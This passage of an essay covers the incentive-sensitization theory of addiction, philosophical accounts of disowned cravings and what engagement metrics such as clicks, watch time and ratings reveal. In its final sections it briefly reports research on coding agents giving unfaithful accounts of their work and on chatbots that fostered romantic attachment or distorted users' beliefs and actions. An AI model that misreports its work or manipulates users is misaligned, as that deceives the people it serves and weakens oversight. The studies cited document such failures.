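Some treatments for Parkinson's disease raise patients' dopamine activity, which would be unethical to do just to test a theory of addiction. Untreated patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioral addictions. Dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly, can reverse this lower risk. Up to 45 percent of patients on such drugs may develop strong new urges, which in some patients become compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or pursuit of sex.

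Other patients develop dopamine dysregulation syndrome, in which they crave the medication itself. They take far more L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, than their doctors prescribe, and some visit several neurologists to get extra prescriptions. Later studies found that the craving can continue, and even get stronger, just after a dose, which is hard to explain if patients are only seeking relief from withdrawal as the last dose wears off, as doctors first assumed.

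These patients like the medication no more than other patients do. In brain scans, L-dopa released more dopamine in them than in other patients, and the amount released correlated with how much they wanted the drug but not with how much they liked it. This is some of the best human evidence for the theory because the dopamine measurements and the ratings of wanting and liking all came from the same people.

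The targets of such urges can also narrow over time. Robinson and Berridge describe a woman with Parkinson's disease who began receiving deep brain stimulation as well as L-dopa. In the first weeks she was euphoric and talkative, fell in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. Her urges later narrowed to a persistent addiction to shopping. Robinson and Berridge think wanting is often broad at first, then attaches to whatever rewards the person happens to encounter, through ordinary learning about cues. A single patient can't establish this, and her mood had risen along with her desires.

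All the Parkinson's evidence is limited because a drug or an electrode was acting on the dopamine system throughout. The cases show what excess dopamine activity can do to desire, but not whether an ordinary reward can produce that excess by itself.

### Why uncertain rewards pull harder

Rats approach and handle a lever more when it predicts food 50 percent of the time than when it predicts food every time, although one might expect them to show about half as much interest in the less reliable lever.

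The formula for a cue's pull shows why this is odd. Suppose the food is worth 1, so the reliable lever has a learned value of 1 and the uncertain lever has 0.5. If κ, the factor for the animal's state, is the same for both, the uncertain lever should attract the rat half as strongly. To attract the rat more strongly than the reliable lever does, it would need a κ more than twice as large. Something about the uncertainty must therefore amplify wanting beyond what the rat has learned to expect.

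Prediction errors suggest one explanation. Once a rat has learned that the reliable lever always delivers food, the error when food arrives is 1 − 1 = 0. The uncertain lever delivers food half the time, so the error is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 when food comes and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 when it doesn't. More learning can't remove these errors, so each delivery of food can keep triggering a burst of dopamine. Repeated, spaced bursts resemble the intermittent pattern that sensitizes rats to cocaine.

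This explanation is a conjecture, but other results support it. Robinson and Berridge report that rats exposed to uncertain rewards later react more strongly to amphetamine and take more of it, as if earlier drug exposure had sensitized them. The rats' dopamine systems also change in ways that resemble the effects of intermittent drug use.

Uncertainty may help explain gambling, in which people spend much of the time waiting for the outcome. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*, a review of the brain research, links wanting to the anticipation and liking to the outcome. Amphetamine releases more dopamine in people with gambling problems than in others, which could be a sign of sensitization or a difference that existed before they gambled. The person scrolling at midnight also meets uncertain rewards, because only some clips are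 funny, but experiments with food and levers can't show how strong the effect is in a video feed.

### Withdrawal, habit and weak control

The main rival is a modern form of the withdrawal account, called opponent-process theory. It proposes that a drug sets off a pleasant process and that the brain responds with an unpleasant one to restore balance. With repeated use, the unpleasant process gets stronger and lasts longer. In an example with invented numbers, a first dose might produce 10 units of pleasure and 2 of displeasure, for a high of 8. After months of use, the displeasure might reach 9. The high is then only 1, and when the drug wears off, the user stays at −9 until the next dose.

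This theory predicts that people relapse because they feel bad, so relieving their distress should end the addiction. Robinson and Berridge reply that many people relapse when they are not in distress. In one study, cocaine users who stopped had modest, short-lived symptoms and no lasting mood disturbance over 28 days. Even happy events, such as a promotion or a lottery win, reportedly increase the risk of relapse in some people.

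The rival theory also has a proposed mechanism, a stress chemical called corticotropin-releasing factor. But the amygdala also releases it in response to food, and stimulating the system can make rats pursue rewards more eagerly without any sign of distress.

Each theory could be right about different drinkers, or about the same drinker at different times. *Neurobiology of Alcohol Dependence* describes dependent drinkers as motivated both by alcohol's rewards and by relief from feeling bad. Ray, Green and Grodin (2021), in their editorial on the Chicago study, *Neurobiological Models of Alcohol Use Disorder in Humans*, accept that the study supports incentive sensitization for some drinkers but deny that it refutes the withdrawal account. The study's participants were well educated and mostly white. Those with a disorder had on average 4.5 of the 11 possible symptoms, and the move from pleasure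 to relief might happen only in more severe cases. Robinson and Berridge also think withdrawal can amplify wanting, so the two accounts are easiest to tell apart in people who relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

Researchers also dispute whether addicted people have too much dopamine activity or too little. Some scans find fewer dopamine receptors in addicted people, and several researchers conclude that a shortage of dopamine leaves them unable to enjoy life without the drug. Robinson and Berridge answer that heavy drug use may have caused the loss of receptors, and that the same people's brains often react strongly to drug cues. They add that a scanner is an unfamiliar place that doesn't signal drugs, so the sensitized response may not appear there. Cocaine users showed that response when they could prepare the drug with their usual equipment, but not without it. This comparison supports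 the appeal to context, which could otherwise be used to excuse almost any negative result.

Habit theories hold that drug use becomes automatic. In 1935, the psychologist Edwin Guthrie described telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking, only for the visitor to point out that Guthrie was smoking. Finishing something to eat had always been his signal to light up. Habit theories predict that people will relapse mostly when their attention wanders, and that they will keep taking the drug even after it has lost its value to them.

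Habit plausibly explains the cigarette in Guthrie's hand, but it explains less well how someone raises money, finds a dealer and negotiates a purchase, often in new circumstances every day. Some habit theorists have added that addictive habits have a special "Must Do!" quality. Robinson and Berridge reply that this quality is most naturally understood as strong motivation, in which case the explanation is motivation rather than habit.

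Other researchers emphasize damage to the prefrontal cortex, which helps people restrain their impulses. If this damage fully explained addiction, addicted people would feel urges of ordinary strength but fail to resist them, and they should have similar trouble with other temptations. Robinson and Berridge accept that drugs can weaken self-control and that this makes sensitization more dangerous, but they argue that the urge itself is also abnormally strong. They cite evidence that drug cues are especially likely to capture the attention of people with drug problems.

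An urge can cause a relapse without being irresistible. Suppose someone has a 99 percent chance of resisting each craving that a cue sets off, independent of the others. The chance of resisting 100 in a row is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. For 300 in a row, it is about 5 percent. Robinson and Berridge call addiction compulsive in roughly this sense. They agree with their critics that addicted people respond to incentives and can often say no, but few people could do so every time.

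The newest alternative is about what happens when drugs are hard to get. Mármol Contreras, Sanchez Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*, point out that a little frustration makes people try harder, while a lot normally makes them give up. They propose that in some addicted people, high frustration no longer has this effect. These people would feel as frustrated as anyone else when a supplier disappears or the price soars, but keep looking. They call incentive sensitization "useful, but incomplete" because it explains why motivation rises but not why it fails to fall. They acknowledge that no research has directly tested their main claim in people.

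### The dispute over opioids

Much of the original evidence for incentive sensitization came from studies of stimulants such as cocaine and amphetamine, which act directly on dopamine. Several researchers doubt that the theory applies to heroin and other opioids. In 2011, Badiani and colleagues argued that dopamine is crucial when animals give themselves stimulants but not when they give themselves opiates. Nutt and colleagues later pointed to a brain-scan study in which 50 milligrams of heroin made addicted people euphoric without any measurable effect on dopamine.

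In their 2026 reply, Robinson and Berridge note that the people in the negative studies had used heroin for about a decade and had taken methadone, a substitute opioid, only 24 hours before the scan. Tolerance could therefore have hidden any response. Two studies of people who were not dependent on opioids did find that an opioid released dopamine, though neither used heroin.

The argument depends partly on how to read the scans. Researchers inject a tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors. When the brain releases dopamine, the dopamine occupies some of the receptors, so less tracer attaches. Morphine reduced the attached tracer by 8 to 9 percent, which critics called very small. But in an earlier experiment with amphetamine, each 1 percent fall in tracer corresponded to a 44 percent rise in dopamine. At that rate, a fall of 8.5 percent means a rise of about 374 percent, to almost five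 times the starting level. The rate might be different for morphine, but a small change in the scan can reflect a large change in dopamine.

If heroin produces euphoria without releasing dopamine, that is a problem for a dopamine theory of heroin addiction, but it fits Berridge and Robinson's view that dopamine doesn't produce pleasure. The morphine study also fits their view, since people with larger dopamine responses reported less of a high.

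The animal evidence on dopamine's role in drug use is mixed. In early experiments, researchers destroyed part of rats' dopamine supply, and the rats took less cocaine but about as much heroin or morphine as before. Robinson and Berridge object that the damage was too small, 17 percent in one study and 50 to 70 percent in another, and that animals can behave fairly normally until they have lost 80 to 90 percent. That can't be the whole answer, because damage of this kind was enough to reduce cocaine use. They concede that cocaine use is easier to disrupt, for reasons nobody understands well. More recent studies support them better. Switching off dopamine neurons reduced how much heroin animals took, and so did some drugs that block the D3 dopamine receptor.

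Opioids can also sensitize the dopamine system in animals. After ten days of morphine, rats released more dopamine in response to a small test dose, both 3 and 30 days later. Earlier morphine also made rats more attracted to a place where they later received the drug, as long as training began at least three days after the earlier doses ended. Rats with intermittent access to fentanyl (5 minutes on, 25 minutes off) took less of it than rats with continuous access, but their motivation to get it increased more, and the increase lasted longer. The results for heroin are harder to interpret because rats with intermittent access took more heroin in total in some experiments.

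In people, the evidence for opioid sensitization is indirect. Heroin users' brains responded more strongly to drug cues, such as pictures, than to cues for tasty food, while other people showed the opposite pattern. But no one has tested whether repeated opioid use makes people release more dopamine, and one study found that a stimulant released less dopamine than normal in people dependent on heroin. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the theory can include opioids. They have a good case that dopamine contributes to wanting opioids, but the claim that opioids sensitize the human dopamine system still rests mostly on studies of rats.

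### Addictions without a drug

Robinson and Berridge's claim that gambling, food or sex can sensitize some people rests mainly on brain scans. Gambling cues set off unusually strong responses in the reward systems of compulsive gamblers, as do food cues in some binge eaters and sexual cues in people in treatment for compulsive sexual behavior. These people also report stronger urges than people who do the same things for recreation.

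Most of these studies compare people who already have a problem with people who don't, so they can't show whether the behavior sensitized the brain or whether people with very reactive brains were more likely to develop the problem. A study like the Chicago one, which began before most of its participants had a disorder, would be much better evidence.

In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls argues that when wanting and liking diverge, the cause is often artificial interference with dopamine, as with amphetamine or cocaine. This is a reason to expect such cases to be uncommon. The experiments on uncertain rewards are the best response to this argument, because they changed rats' dopamine systems just by making the food supply unreliable.

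## When a craving is disowned

A smoker with a sensitized dopamine system may crave cigarettes intensely and be content to smoke them, while another may have milder cravings but hate every one of those cravings. Philosophers have argued for half a century about what it means to reject one's own desire, often using addicts as examples.

### Three addicts with the same craving

The best-known example is in Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt imagined an addict who wants to take a drug and also wants not to take it. This is an ordinary conflict, but the addict also wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this desire about his other desires a second-order volition. The addict tries everything he can think of to resist the craving but takes the drug anyway, so he can meaningfully say that he took it against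 his will. Gary Watson reprinted the essay in *Free Will* (1982) along with a rival account of his own.

Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. Frankfurt also describes a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better, but has no wish to take the drug.

Frankfurt describes two other addicts with the same physical condition as the unwilling one. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and would try to revive the craving if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires wins. He may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be moved by the craving. Frankfurt also counts animals and very young children as wantons, and thinks adults sometimes act the same way.

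Only the unwilling addict disowns his craving. The wanton neither endorses nor rejects his. Much late-night scrolling may be like the wanton's case, since the person scrolling may never have wondered whether they would rather not feel drawn to the app.

As Sripada (2017) points out in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, neither addict controls what he does, so the difference between them can't be one of control. Frankfurt thought the willing addict could still be morally responsible for taking the drug, because he had made the desire his own.

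### Watson's alternative

Watson objected that a second-order volition is just one more desire. If the addict's desires about his desires conflict, he would need a third level to settle the conflict, and then perhaps a fourth. Frankfurt had anticipated this problem and answered that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one desire. Watson found this answer arbitrary, because stopping at one level doesn't explain why the desire at that level is more the person's own than the others.

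Watson distinguished desiring something from valuing it. People's values are the aims and principles that they would describe, in a calm and honest moment, as part of a good and defensible life. Many desires arise independently of those values. For example, a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, even though he sees no merit at all in doing so.

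A person can also want something more strongly than they think it merits. The scroller's desire is more likely to be of this kind. They may think a funny clip is worth something, but less than an hour's sleep. If asked whether they approve of watching short videos, they could truthfully say yes, even though they disown the pull that keeps them watching at midnight.

The timing of the question also matters because, as Watson notes, some desires temporarily change what people judge to be worthwhile. Someone may judge one more clip to be worth watching, then change their mind after putting the phone down.

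Watson also did not think that people would be better off without urges. People can value an appetite itself, as well as what it leads them to do. Part of the value of a meal comes from hunger, and a person who lived on tasteless capsules and never felt hungry would have lost something.

Frankfurt and Watson disagree most clearly about whether second-order volitions can be capricious. Frankfurt allows this, while Watson ties these volitions to judgments about what is worth doing. On both accounts, approving of something is different from wanting it or enjoying it.

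### Eight combinations

Wanting, liking and endorsement can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. In the table, "no" under endorsement means that the person would rather not act that way, so someone with no view, like the wanton, fits neither answer. In the rows without wanting, endorsement means that the person approves of doing the thing.

| Wanting | Liking | Endorsement | Everyday case |
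|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | A hungry person sits down to a good dinner with friends. |
| yes | yes | no | A cocaine user enjoys the high and wishes the craving would go away. |
| yes | no | yes | A novelist feels drawn back to a difficult draft, finds the writing miserable and is glad of the pull. |
| yes | no | no | Someone keeps scrolling at midnight after the clips have stopped being fun. |
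| no | yes | yes | A swimmer never feels an urge to go to the pool but enjoys it once there. |
| no | yes | no | An office worker enjoys a colleague's cruel gossip, never seeks it out and thinks it wrong to listen. |
| no | no | yes | A patient goes to the dentist. |
| no | no | no | A viewer sits through an advertisement that started by itself. |

Unlike the dental patient, the novelist is drawn to her draft. If she sat down to write only because she had decided to finish the book, she would have a considered desire without wanting.

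Her case shows that people don't necessarily disown what they want without liking, and the cocaine user's case shows that they may disown something they like very much. So a company that could measure pleasure perfectly would still not know what its users endorse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people enjoy 70 of 100 evenings on an app. On reflection, they disown the craving that kept them there on 15 of those evenings and on 12 of the 30 they didn't enjoy. If the company prevented all 30 evenings that people didn't enjoy, it would prevent 12 of the 27 evenings with a disowned craving and leave the other 15. It would also prevent 18 evenings on which people didn't disown the craving.

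The same gap appears in online discussions of wanting and liking. *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited*, a forum post by Yvain, describes a gambler who hates every second at the slot machines but keeps playing so as not to miss the jackpot. Yvain asks whether this is an addict or just someone who enjoys jackpots and is willing to put up with the playing to win one. The addict and the willing player could have the same levels of wanting and liking, but the gambler's own view of the playing would help to tell them apart.

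Yvain also mentions browsing Reddit for half an hour because fetching a much better book from the next room would take ten seconds of effort. Yvain concludes that the language of preferences isn't much use in such cases. One commenter replied that preferences may describe behavior badly and still be needed for deciding what to do, since the future can only turn out one way. This is a good reply, and it applies to recommender systems. Even if a user has no single, stable preference between the feed and the book, the system has to put something at the top of the screen.

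### How a craving bypasses judgment

Frankfurt and Watson described the unwilling addict's conflict without explaining what in the brain could produce it. The philosopher Richard Holton worked on that question with Kent Berridge. Their paper *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (2014) rejects both the idea that addicts are automata and the idea that they are ordinary choosers with unusual tastes. Relapse after withdrawal also counts against the second idea, because ordinary choosers who knew how bad addiction is and had no symptoms left to avoid would be the least likely to take the drug again.

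A considered desire fades when the belief behind it changes, as when someone who wants to visit St. Petersburg decides that Moscow would be a better trip. Holton and Berridge argue that cravings don't fade this way, because the brain forms them independently of beliefs about what is good.

An animal that eats many kinds of food needs some way to favor the good ones. It could form beliefs about which foods are good and then desire those. Or it could let each experience adjust the strength of its desire directly, using a running average:

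New strength = old strength + (value of this sample − old strength) ÷ number of samples, including this one

Suppose an animal has tried a food nine times and its desire for it has a strength of 2. If the tenth sample is worth 7, the correction is (7 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.5, and the desire rises to 2.5. If the tenth sample is worth 2, the correction is zero. This correction resembles the prediction error in the learning theory of dopamine, but it changes a desire rather than a prediction.

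Holton and Berridge propose that dopamine carries the correction, and that addictive drugs artificially increase it. If a drug adds 0.5 to the correction, the desire rises to 2.5, as it would after a sample worth 7, even though this sample was worth only 2. The brain attaches the stronger desire to whatever the person is consuming and to the cues around it. That desire is for the drug itself, so learning that the drug brings no pleasure doesn't remove it.

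In this account, dopamine also amplifies a person's current desire, which would explain why eating one peanut leads to eating many. Holton and Berridge cite an experiment in which people who had eaten a full sandwich lunch ate more pizza after a small taste of pizza, and more ice cream after a taste of ice cream. They suggest, more tentatively, that the signal that sets off the craving uses glutamate, another chemical messenger, but admit that the evidence is "far from overwhelming".

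Holton and Berridge compare a craving of this kind to an intention, because it leads to action unless something stops it. The addict doesn't experience it as one consideration to weigh against others, and can therefore judge correctly that the drug is worthless and take it a minute later. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgment akrasia.

Self-control can stop people from acting on a craving they disown, but it takes effort, and stress, tiredness and earlier use of self-control all weaken it. People also use it more when they expect it to achieve something. Anesthesiologists and airline pilots who know that one failed drug test will end their careers are remarkably good at giving up drugs. A vague worry about health works less well, since one more dose will hardly matter, just as one more video clip will hardly affect a night's sleep.

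Frankfurt's addict always acts on his craving, but people can resist cravings, as Pickard (2024) also holds. A person can therefore disown a craving that they resist on most nights, provided that they sometimes act on it.

The theory explains how a craving can be independent of a person's judgment, but not whether the person will endorse or reject the craving. The willing addict's craving would be just as independent of his beliefs, and he is happy to have it.

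Holton and Berridge also distinguish drugs from gambling, shopping and the internet. As far as they know, these activities don't short-circuit the dopamine system, so the desire for them must have started with something pleasant or otherwise beneficial. The desire then weakens very slowly, even if the person stops enjoying the activity or changes their mind about it. A person could therefore still want to use an app that was good two years ago. If they used it, they would be acting against their judgment, as a drug addict does, but the process that created the desire would have worked normally. There is then less reason to call the desire itself defective, and the person's own judgment of it matters more.

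### Whether reflection deserves the last word

That verdict can be mistaken. *Praise, blame and the whole self* (Arpaly and Schroeder, 1999) describes people who do the right thing while believing it is wrong. Its example, as Rudy-Hiller recounts it in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes he is stealing from Jim's owner, but he responds to Jim as a fellow human being. If reflective judgment settled which actions are truly a person's own, Huck's kindness would be less his own than a decision to turn Jim in.

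Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder concluded that reflection has no such special authority. They argue that an action reflects the person to the extent that its motives are deeply held and fit with the rest of the personality. Someone raised to think of rest as laziness might disapprove of spending an evening on silly videos for no better reason than Huck had for disapproving of himself.

Watson has a partial reply, because he distinguishes values from attitudes people have merely absorbed. A person may feel a strong aversion to divorce because of their upbringing while seeing no reason to stay married. Guilt about videos could be like this, and might disappear when the person thinks it over. But Huck's disapproval could survive calm, honest reflection, since he has never heard a better argument.

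Clarke (*Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, 2020) argues that a careful reading of the novel doesn't support the lesson Arpaly draws from it. That matters less than it may seem, because the objection requires only that someone like Huck could exist.

Rudy-Hiller replies with a different version of the story, in which Huck overcomes his sympathy, follows his conscience and turns Jim in. Huck would deserve blame, even though he acted against what he cares about most deeply. Rudy-Hiller concludes that philosophers can discuss praise and blame without deciding which part of someone is the real self. It is useful to leave that question open with cravings too. Huck disowns his impulse to help Jim, yet it is good that he acts on it, so the fact that a person disowns a desire doesn't settle whether anyone should help them resist it.

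The rival theories mostly agree about drug cravings. Huck's sympathy responds to something real about Jim, while a sensitized craving can grow even when what the drug gives the user hasn't improved. Arpaly and Schroeder can say that such a craving fits poorly with the rest of the addict's personality. Their later theory, which Pober (2024) summarizes and revises in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, holds that to desire something is for the brain's reward system to treat it as a reward. This lets them separate how much an addict desires a drug from how strongly the drug drives behavior. The theories disagree more about the person who feels bad about resting, whose disapproval is as suspect as the desire.

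*What Is the Difference between Weakness of Will and Compulsion* defends a more modest role for reflection. On this view, giving in to a desire is weakness of will if the person would, on reflection, give any weight to acting on it for some purpose other than getting rid of it. Otherwise, it is compulsion. By this test, a viewer who gives in because the next clip might be funny is weak-willed, while one who watches only to get rid of the urge is acting compulsively. Both might say they wish they had stopped, so asking only about regret would not distinguish them.

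A person's approval of a desire can also be manufactured. In his introduction to the 1982 volume, Watson asks about the citizens of *Brave New World*, who might wholeheartedly approve of the desires their conditioning gave them. He concedes that neither Frankfurt's account nor his own deals with this. A feed that changed what its users approve of could lead them to stop disowning a craving without weakening it.

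Outsiders are no more reliable at judging which desires are really a person's own. In a study by Newman, Knobe and Bloom, described on OUPblog, people's own moral views influenced which side of a conflicted man they saw as his true self. A researcher who thinks short videos are worthless will easily conclude that the person in bed, deep down, wants to sleep.

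## What clicks, time spent and continued conversation measure

The timing of an engagement signal gives a first clue to whether it measures wanting or liking, because wanting acts mostly before a reward and liking acts once it arrives. A click comes before the user has seen the item, so the pleasure of that item can't have caused it. Watch time builds up while the user watches, and a thumbs up usually comes afterwards. Usefulness, habit and the app's design also affect these signals.

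### Clicks

Someone may click on a headline because they feel an urge to see the story, expect to enjoy it, need it for work, or click on the top story every morning. Having enjoyed similar stories before can add to the urge.

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, used six months of logs from a mobile news app to compare users' clicks with their stated interests. For 77 percent of 698 users, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests, but the figure was still 62 percent when Park shuffled the lists of interests among users.

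Park also compared each user's stated interests with the three categories they clicked most, dividing the number of categories on both lists by the number on at least one. For example, someone who lists politics, business and science but clicks most on politics, sports and celebrities scores 0.2, because one of the five categories is on both lists. The median score was 0.2 and the average was 0.23.

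These low scores don't show that people click on things they wish they didn't. Someone who lists ten interests and clicks on only three of them scores 0.3, even though every click matches a listed interest. Sparse data also lowered the scores, and the average was 0.31 among users with at least ten clicks. The app's layout probably mattered too, because 65 percent of clicks came through sections that displayed headlines. The logs also record only that someone opened an article, not whether they read it.

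In a feed that plays videos automatically, users don't have to click to watch. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) calls the click-through rate a misleading proxy for satisfaction in such feeds. Watch time gives platforms a signal for every video they show.

### Time spent

Watch time combines quick skips, partial views, completions and replays. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a study of YouTube Shorts, points out that people may watch for a long time because they enjoy a video or because they are watching passively. Someone might also sit through a dull clip to see the promised ending. Short views are just as ambiguous, since the viewer may have disliked the video or quickly gotten what they needed.

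The length of a video distorts the signal further. Suppose someone watches all of a 20-second joke, then gives up on a two-minute recipe after 30 seconds. The recipe scores higher on seconds watched, but the joke scores higher on the share watched, at 100 percent versus 25 percent. A system trained on seconds will tend to favor long videos, and one trained on the share watched will tend to favor short ones.

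To correct for this, Chang and colleagues' model first predicts a viewer's response from the video's length, the viewer's general habits and the circumstances of the session. It then explains the remaining differences with three scores, which measure how much the person watches, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative. Liked and disliked videos had about the same score for watching and differed most on the third score. The model's design encourages this separation, but the result still illustrates how a system trained only on watch time would treat two complete views of a video as equal, even if one viewer pressed like and the other pressed dislike. In a two-week test, ranking videos with the model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67 percent, although the paper doesn't define that measure.

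Watch time and similar signals follow satisfaction on average. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey on the video platform Kuaishou that asked viewers whether they were satisfied with the current video. Behavioral signals were higher than a viewer's own average on videos they called satisfying, and lower on the others. The question appeared only after seven seconds or half the video, so people who skipped right away never saw it. About 0.5 percent of views triggered the question and under 2 percent of those produced a response, which is fewer than 100 answers per million views.

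Predictions about individual videos are less reliable. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the company's earlier rules of thumb for identifying people's interests had a precision of 48.3 percent, meaning that people agreed with fewer than half of the matches the rules identified. A model trained on survey answers reached 63.2 percent. This is compatible with the Kuaishou result, because satisfied and dissatisfied viewers can differ clearly on average even if predictions for a single viewer and video often fail.

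Time spent also depends on what the app offers next. *WatchLens* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,000 popular short videos in five categories. Next to each video, one group saw suggestions from the same category, while the other saw suggestions from all five. Although the videos came from the same pool, the suggestions appeared to affect how long people watched each one and whether they went on to another. Wadsley, Covey and Ihssen (2021) note in *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives* that endless feeds can also prolong use because they have no natural stopping point.

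### How often people check

Opening an app, like clicking, happens before the person experiences what is there. If this timing matters, how often people check an app should reflect wanting more closely than how long they stay does. Wadsley and Ihssen (2022), in *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, provide the most direct evidence on this.

The researchers recruited 411 people aged 18 to 30 for an online study in 2020. Participants saw the logos of social media apps they had used in the past week, each with a red notification badge, and rated how much the logo made them want to check the app. The researchers subtracted the ratings for two other apps, so that people who feel like checking everything wouldn't score highly. Participants also rated four statements about enjoying social media and four about urges to use it. They reported using social media for 4.6 hours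 a day on average, and the median participant checked it every half hour.

| | Time spent | Frequency of checking | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction to logos (correlation) | .03 | .21 | .08 |
| Liking, holding wanting constant | .17 | .10 | .09 |
| Wanting, holding liking constant | .16 | .39 | .38 |

The bottom two rows show how closely each kind of use followed one rating when the other rating was held constant. Problematic use is the number of addiction-like symptoms a person reported, out of nine. Only 6 percent had five or more, the suggested cutoff for addiction, although 30 percent believed they were addicted and 61 percent thought they used social media too much.

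People who reacted more strongly to the logos checked more often, but they didn't stay longer. Checking was also much more closely related to wanting than to liking. Liking predicted time spent slightly better than wanting did (.17 versus .16), but that difference is far too small to mean much in a sample of this size.

A reaction-time task gave a similar result. Participants pressed keys that made a logo appear to move closer or further away. On average, they took 666 milliseconds to approach a social media logo and 784 to approach another app's logo. Participants with a stronger tendency to approach social media checked it slightly more often, but they didn't spend more time on it or report more problems.

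These results are evidence against the claim that every kind of engagement measures wanting. If that were true, wanting should have predicted time spent much better than liking did, and people who reacted strongly to the logos should have stayed longer. The results better fit the narrower claim that frequent checking is a stronger sign of wanting than long use is.

Even the narrower claim is uncertain, partly because of how the questions were worded. One statement about wanting was "When I see my phone, I experience a strong desire to check social media", and the logo ratings were also about checking. People who check often would probably score high on both, whatever their reason for checking. Participants also estimated their own use and answered the questions only once, so the study can't show that wanting caused the checking. In an earlier study by the same researchers, liking mattered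 less for time spent. Only 7 percent of participants mentioned using TikTok, so the results might differ for short-video feeds.

Wanting and liking together accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in checking and only 7 percent in time spent. Other motives explain some of the rest. In a survey of the same 411 people, Wadsley and colleagues found that frequent checking was associated with seeking social approval, comparing oneself with others, fear of missing out and looking for enjoyable content. Long use was associated with self-expression, documenting one's life and a desire for negative interactions, such as trolling. People who check often may therefore be looking for pleasure as well as responding to an urge, and long sessions aren't necessarily pleasant.

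### Returning the next day

Someone may return to an app because they enjoyed yesterday's videos, crave more, always open it at breakfast, or have a message from a friend.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested whether people's opinions of a video help predict whether they will return. Their model used people's past behavior and other information to predict whether they would watch videos on the platform the next day, and it was right 78.0 percent of the time. Adding people's answers about whether a video had been worth their time left accuracy at 78.0 percent, and adding their answers about whether it matched their interests raised it only to 78.2 percent. Adding their answers about how likely they were to return for more posts like that one raised it to 83.0 percent.

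An answer about a single video can help predict whether someone comes back to an app, as the answers to the question about returning did. People who rated a type of content as worth their time also tended to say they would return for it. But a person can correctly expect to be back tomorrow night and wish they wouldn't be, so even an accurate forecast of return doesn't measure endorsement.

### Further messages and thumbs up

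Some developers train chatbots to make users more likely to send another message, but users often write again because the last answer was bad. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 109 conversations for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* and found that more than half of users' later messages gave feedback on the previous answer. Most of this feedback was negative, with users rephrasing their request, pointing out a mistake or asking for something that was missing.

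Those conversations were with older chatbots, but users send newer systems messages of this kind too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined conversations in which users challenged what a coding agent (an AI system that writes and tests software) had told them about its work. From the challenge onward, 40 percent of the users' messages expressed dissatisfaction, versus 18 percent in a comparison sample. Excluding the first challenges, the figure was 31 percent. One user reran the program's build and reported that it was "broken still".

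Frustrated users also leave. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) found that messages to ChatGPT such as "thats still wrong" were among the strongest signs that a user would not continue. Thank-you messages often came at the end of a successful exchange. A conversation can therefore be short because the chatbot failed or because it solved the problem at once.

Other conversations continue because of attachment. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined logs of people's delusional spirals with chatbots and found that conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to exchange them. Either way, a message count doesn't distinguish a romance from a useful lesson or a long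 debugging session.

A thumbs up comes after the user has read the reply, so it should be better evidence of liking or usefulness, but the user often hasn't acted on the reply yet. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 user-rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by writing the user's entire message to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average.

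Ratings were well below average when there were signs that Claude had in fact distorted a user's actions or value judgments. Those signs often included regret, as when someone sends a message Claude drafted and later writes "it wasn't me". But ratings stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, probably because they hadn't realized it. A thumbs up can therefore record sincere approval that the user would later withdraw.

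Likes on a video feed are also hard to interpret because some people press the button much more readily than others. In Chang and colleagues' model, the part that used only the video's length, the viewer's habits and the session predicted likes better than the part meant to capture how well the video suited the viewer. The two parts together did much better than either alone, so a like is more informative when the system accounts for how freely that person gives them.

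### Why behavior alone can't reveal values

Suppose an app could predict every swipe the person in bed will make. It still couldn't work out from the swipes what that person values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They treat behavior as the result of a person's values and a "planner", which is the process, including any biases, that turns those values into actions:

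Behavior = planner(values)

For any values at all, some planner would produce exactly the behavior that the app observes. The swipes fit all of these explanations:

- The person values the clips more than sleep and chooses perfectly.
- The person values sleep more, but wanting overrides their judgment.
- The person values nothing and swipes mechanically.
- The person hates the clips and always picks the worst option.

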